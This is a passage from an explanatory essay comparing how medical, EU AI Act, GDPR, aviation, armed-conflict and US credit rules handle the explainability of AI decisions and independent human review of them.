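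If doctors can't check each sepsis alert, the FDA examines the alarm system itself rather than concluding that hospitals should do without it. Engineers similarly tested the collision avoidance system before pilots had to obey it. Under this approach, doctors have no particular duty to understand a regulated alarm.

She has no such duty under the exemption either. The fourth criterion is about what the developer intends the software to make possible, so a doctor who never opens the explanation doesn't violate it. Medical negligence law might still hold her responsible for a careless prescription. But the exemption ensures only that she has the opportunity to find independent grounds, which is less than the strong version of the indirect reading requires.

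### Three articles of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for permitted systems to "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, justifies the law partly on the ground that people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision, and so can't easily tell whether it treated someone unfairly. That is an argument for the direct reading, but the Act itself requires less than that reading would.

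Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Interpreting an output of 0.8 could mean knowing that it stands for an 80% risk of sepsis, or knowing why this patient's risk is 80%. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and, "where applicable", information for explaining its outputs. The developer of a model that nobody can explain might argue that it has no such information to provide.

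Article 14 requires that the person overseeing the system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and ignore or override that output. To ignore or override it well, she needs grounds that don't come from the machine, but the article doesn't require her to have any before she accepts a recommendation.

The EU AI Act makes an exception for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. They don't have to know how the software made the match, because they can compare the faces themselves. This is close to the strong form of the indirect reading, except that both people know the machine's conclusion before they look. EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for police, migration, border control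 and asylum work if they consider two checks disproportionate.

Article 86 gives a person who suffers a significant adverse decision the right to an explanation of the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". A bank might tell a loan applicant that its software gave her a score of 40, and that a loan officer refused her because of the score and her existing debts. This describes the decision fairly well, but it doesn't explain why the software gave her a 40. The right covers only uses listed in the Act's third annex. The list includes emergency triage but not most medical devices, so the man on the surgical ward would probably have no right to an explanation under this article.

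Hardly any of this applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in June the European Parliament adopted a law postponing them, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Council gave final approval the same month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Articles 13 and 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Article 86 kept its original date, but it depends on the postponed rules to define which systems are high-risk, so people probably can't rely on it before December 2027.

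Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments are more cosmetic than real, and that the EU has mostly given itself more time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. The delay also gives the Commission and the standards bodies a chance to define "interpret", which they will need to do before a hospital can know whether it has complied.

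### The procedure "actually applied"

Under the General Data Protection Regulation, Europeans already have a right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, had to decide what that phrase means.

The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month. According to heise online's *ECJ: Credit rating agencies must justify decisions on request*, the company cited a lack of creditworthiness and referred only to an automated check by a credit agency, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that the agency hadn't told her enough about the logic behind the check, but it was unclear what the agency had to provide.

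The CJEU ruled that the agency must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" excludes the indirect reading. The agency can't search her file for another reason to doubt her creditworthiness and offer that instead, even if that reason would have justified a refusal.

The court also required an explanation that she could understand, which ruled out a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step. The court suggested that the agency might satisfy the rule by telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to asking the sepsis doctor what would have made the alert disappear. If the agency believes that an answer would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the secrets against her right.

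This right applies only when a decision is fully automated, but the court defines that broadly. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A lender whose staff reach their own conclusions may fall outside the rule and so have to reveal less about the machine.

### What pilots and aviation engineers need to know

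The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides explanations by who needs them. Electronics Era's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Safety Critical Systems* describes the two categories as operational explainability, for a system's users, and development explainability, for its developers. Users generally don't want the model's internal details.

EASA's 2024 concept paper described explainability as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. This definition is direct because it concerns how the results arise, but the detail and timing can vary a great deal. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that the level of explanation "should be fit for the safety and operational context". For a pilot with 35 seconds to avoid a collision,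 a suitable explanation might be only the command to climb.

This division fits what current methods can do. Engineers have months to trace a model's behaviour and look for shortcuts before it is installed in an aircraft, while a crew can use only a few facts in flight. But the division can leave individual recommendations unexplained, as can the proposal to have auditors understand a hospital's sepsis system.

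EASA also allows independent checking to replace some official scrutiny. Organisations sometimes have to qualify their software tools, which means producing evidence that the tools are reliable enough for their purpose. EASA suggests that a tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs. Suppose a program drafts a maintenance schedule. If an engineer checks every entry against the manufacturer's manual, the basis for the program's draft doesn't matter much. If she checks only a sample, the airline is relying on the program, which then needs qualification in proportion to the risk. FDA also lets independent review replace some official scrutiny, but it asks whether doctors could review the basis, whereas EASA asks whether people do verify the output.

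EASA's rules are still proposals. It published the first set in November 2025 in response to the section of the AI Act that contains Articles 13 and 14, so the rules would bring much the same requirements into aviation. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had still not responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

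Ryan also describes FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit program that would help crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. Its developer, Kairós Aeroespacial, intends the program's reasoning to be traceable and says that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". If the program recommends diverting to another airport, a display of the weather, fuel and runway length would let the crew judge the diversion for themselves. They might assume the display also explains why the program ranked that airport first, but only tests of the program could show whether it does.

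Both readings need a human to apply them. EASA's categories start at Level 0, in which AI gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions. AI assists people at Level 1, acts under human oversight at Level 2, and operates with little or no human intervention at Level 3. In June 2026, EASA published draft guidance that covers Level 3 and includes operations in which the human user is remote or absent. Engineers can examine such a system in advance, and investigators can examine it after an accident, but nobody reviews a recommendation before the aircraft acts on it.

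### A commander and a suggested target

The law of armed conflict places duties on the people who plan or decide on attacks, whatever tools they use, and doesn't mention explainability. Under Article 57 of the 1977 first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, they must "do everything feasible to verify" that a target isn't civilian. They must also call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If they doubt whether someone is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but accepts that commanders must take feasible precautions.

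These duties are much closer to the indirect reading than to the direct one. Commanders have always received reports from informants whose motives and reasoning they couldn't inspect. The legal test is whether the information supports the attack, not what led someone to propose it. If a machine picks out a building because of a meaningless pattern in its data, but reliable drone footage shows soldiers firing rockets from the roof, the commander has verified that it is a military target.

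Tribunals judge commanders by what they knew at the time. In 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg ruled on the case of the German general Lothar Rendulic, who had destroyed towns and villages across northern Norway because he expected Soviet troops to pursue his army. The Soviet troops did not pursue it, but the tribunal acquitted him on that charge because he could honestly have thought the destruction necessary, given the situation as it appeared to him.

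Under this standard, a commander could argue that a targeting system's record of 95% accuracy was part of the information she had, and that she reasonably believed its output. The treaty doesn't settle whether that would count as verification. Relying on the record would be hard to call "everything feasible" if an analyst could have compared the suggestion with other intelligence in ten minutes. But if missiles were approaching a ship, the crew might have no better information than the system's output.

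The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, published its position on autonomous weapons in 2021. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Understanding a weapon's effects requires less than the direct reading does, because a commander might know where and when a weapon will strike without knowing how its software works. But to predict what it would strike in an unfamiliar town, she would need to know which features trigger it, and so at least part of the basis for its choice of targets. The proposed ban covers only weapons that select targets without human intervention. For software that suggests targets, the ICRC's main concern is that it should support human judgement and not replace it.

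Governments' own policies vary. The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy requires AI systems and their outputs to be "appropriately understood by relevant individuals", which leans towards the direct reading. A 2023 US Department of Defense directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Like the pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, the directive preserves a human role without specifying what the human must know.

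The Israeli army has described a requirement closer to the strong version of the indirect reading. It said in 2024 that analysts must examine each suggested target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. It was responding to a report in *+972 Magazine* about Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. Israeli intelligence officers had told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that he was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The army rejected this account and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

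If the officers were right, their check had almost no value. Nearly everyone the system marked was male, so a man it had misidentified would pass the check as easily as one it had identified correctly. In the formula for checking recommendations, *a* and *b* would be almost equal, and about 10% of the approved targets would still be wrong. The army's stated rule and the officers' account could both be true, because requiring independent examination achieves little unless someone measures how many mistakes it catches.

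### Credit notices

American lending law is the clearest example of the direct reading, though it protects borrowers from unfair treatment, not physical danger. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. Telling her that her score was too low isn't enough. The official commentary requires the reasons to describe the factors "actually considered or scored".

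The commentary gives the example of a lender whose scoring system counts the age of an applicant's car. If that was a main reason for refusing the applicant, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The lender can't substitute a more sensible reason, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission couldn't defend its order on grounds it hadn't used. But the lender doesn't have to show that the age of a car is a good reason.

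Identifying the principal reasons isn't always simple. The commentary accepts different methods, such as comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who barely passed, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 100 and an applicant has 75 points:

| Factor | Applicant | People who barely passed | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 38 | 46 |
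| Payment history | 25 | 32 | 34 |
| Age of car | 20 | 30 | 25 |

Compared with the people who barely passed, she loses the most points on the age of her car (10 points), but compared with all applicants, she loses the most on income (16 points). Both explanations of her score are accurate. With a neural network, whose factors don't simply add up, the lender has even more freedom to choose which explanation to give.

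The requirement remains in place in 2026. It comes from an Act of Congress, so a regulator can't remove it by withdrawing guidance. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, proposed narrowing parts of the regulation that deal with discrimination, but it did not propose changing the notice requirements.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Wording | Reading adopted | Gap left open |
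|---|---|---|---|
| Cures Act exemption (US medicine) | "independently review the basis" | Both: doctors should see the basis and rely on their own judgement | Doctors don't have to carry out the review, and FDA sets no test of whether an explanation is faithful |
| AI Act, Article 13 | "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" | Possibly direct, depending on what "interpret" means | Developers may have no explanation to give |
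| AI Act, Article 14 | "disregard, override or reverse the output" | Mostly neither, but indirect for remote identification | An overseer can usually accept an output without grounds of her own |
| AI Act, Article 86 | "the main elements of the decision taken" | Both, in part, for the person affected | Most medical devices fall outside it |
| GDPR, as the CJEU interprets it | "the procedure and principles actually applied" | Direct, for the person affected | It may not apply if humans reach their own conclusions |
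| EASA's framework (proposed) | "fit for the safety and operational context" | Direct, with separate explanations for engineers and users | Crews may get very little in an emergency, and some operations have no human present |
| Additional Protocol I (armed conflict) | "do everything feasible to verify" | Indirect | Commanders may argue that a track record is verification enough |
| British defence policy | "appropriately understood by relevant individuals" | Direct, loosely | It doesn't settle who must understand how much |
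| Regulation B (US credit) | "actually considered or scored" | Direct, for the applicant | A true reason may still be a bad one |
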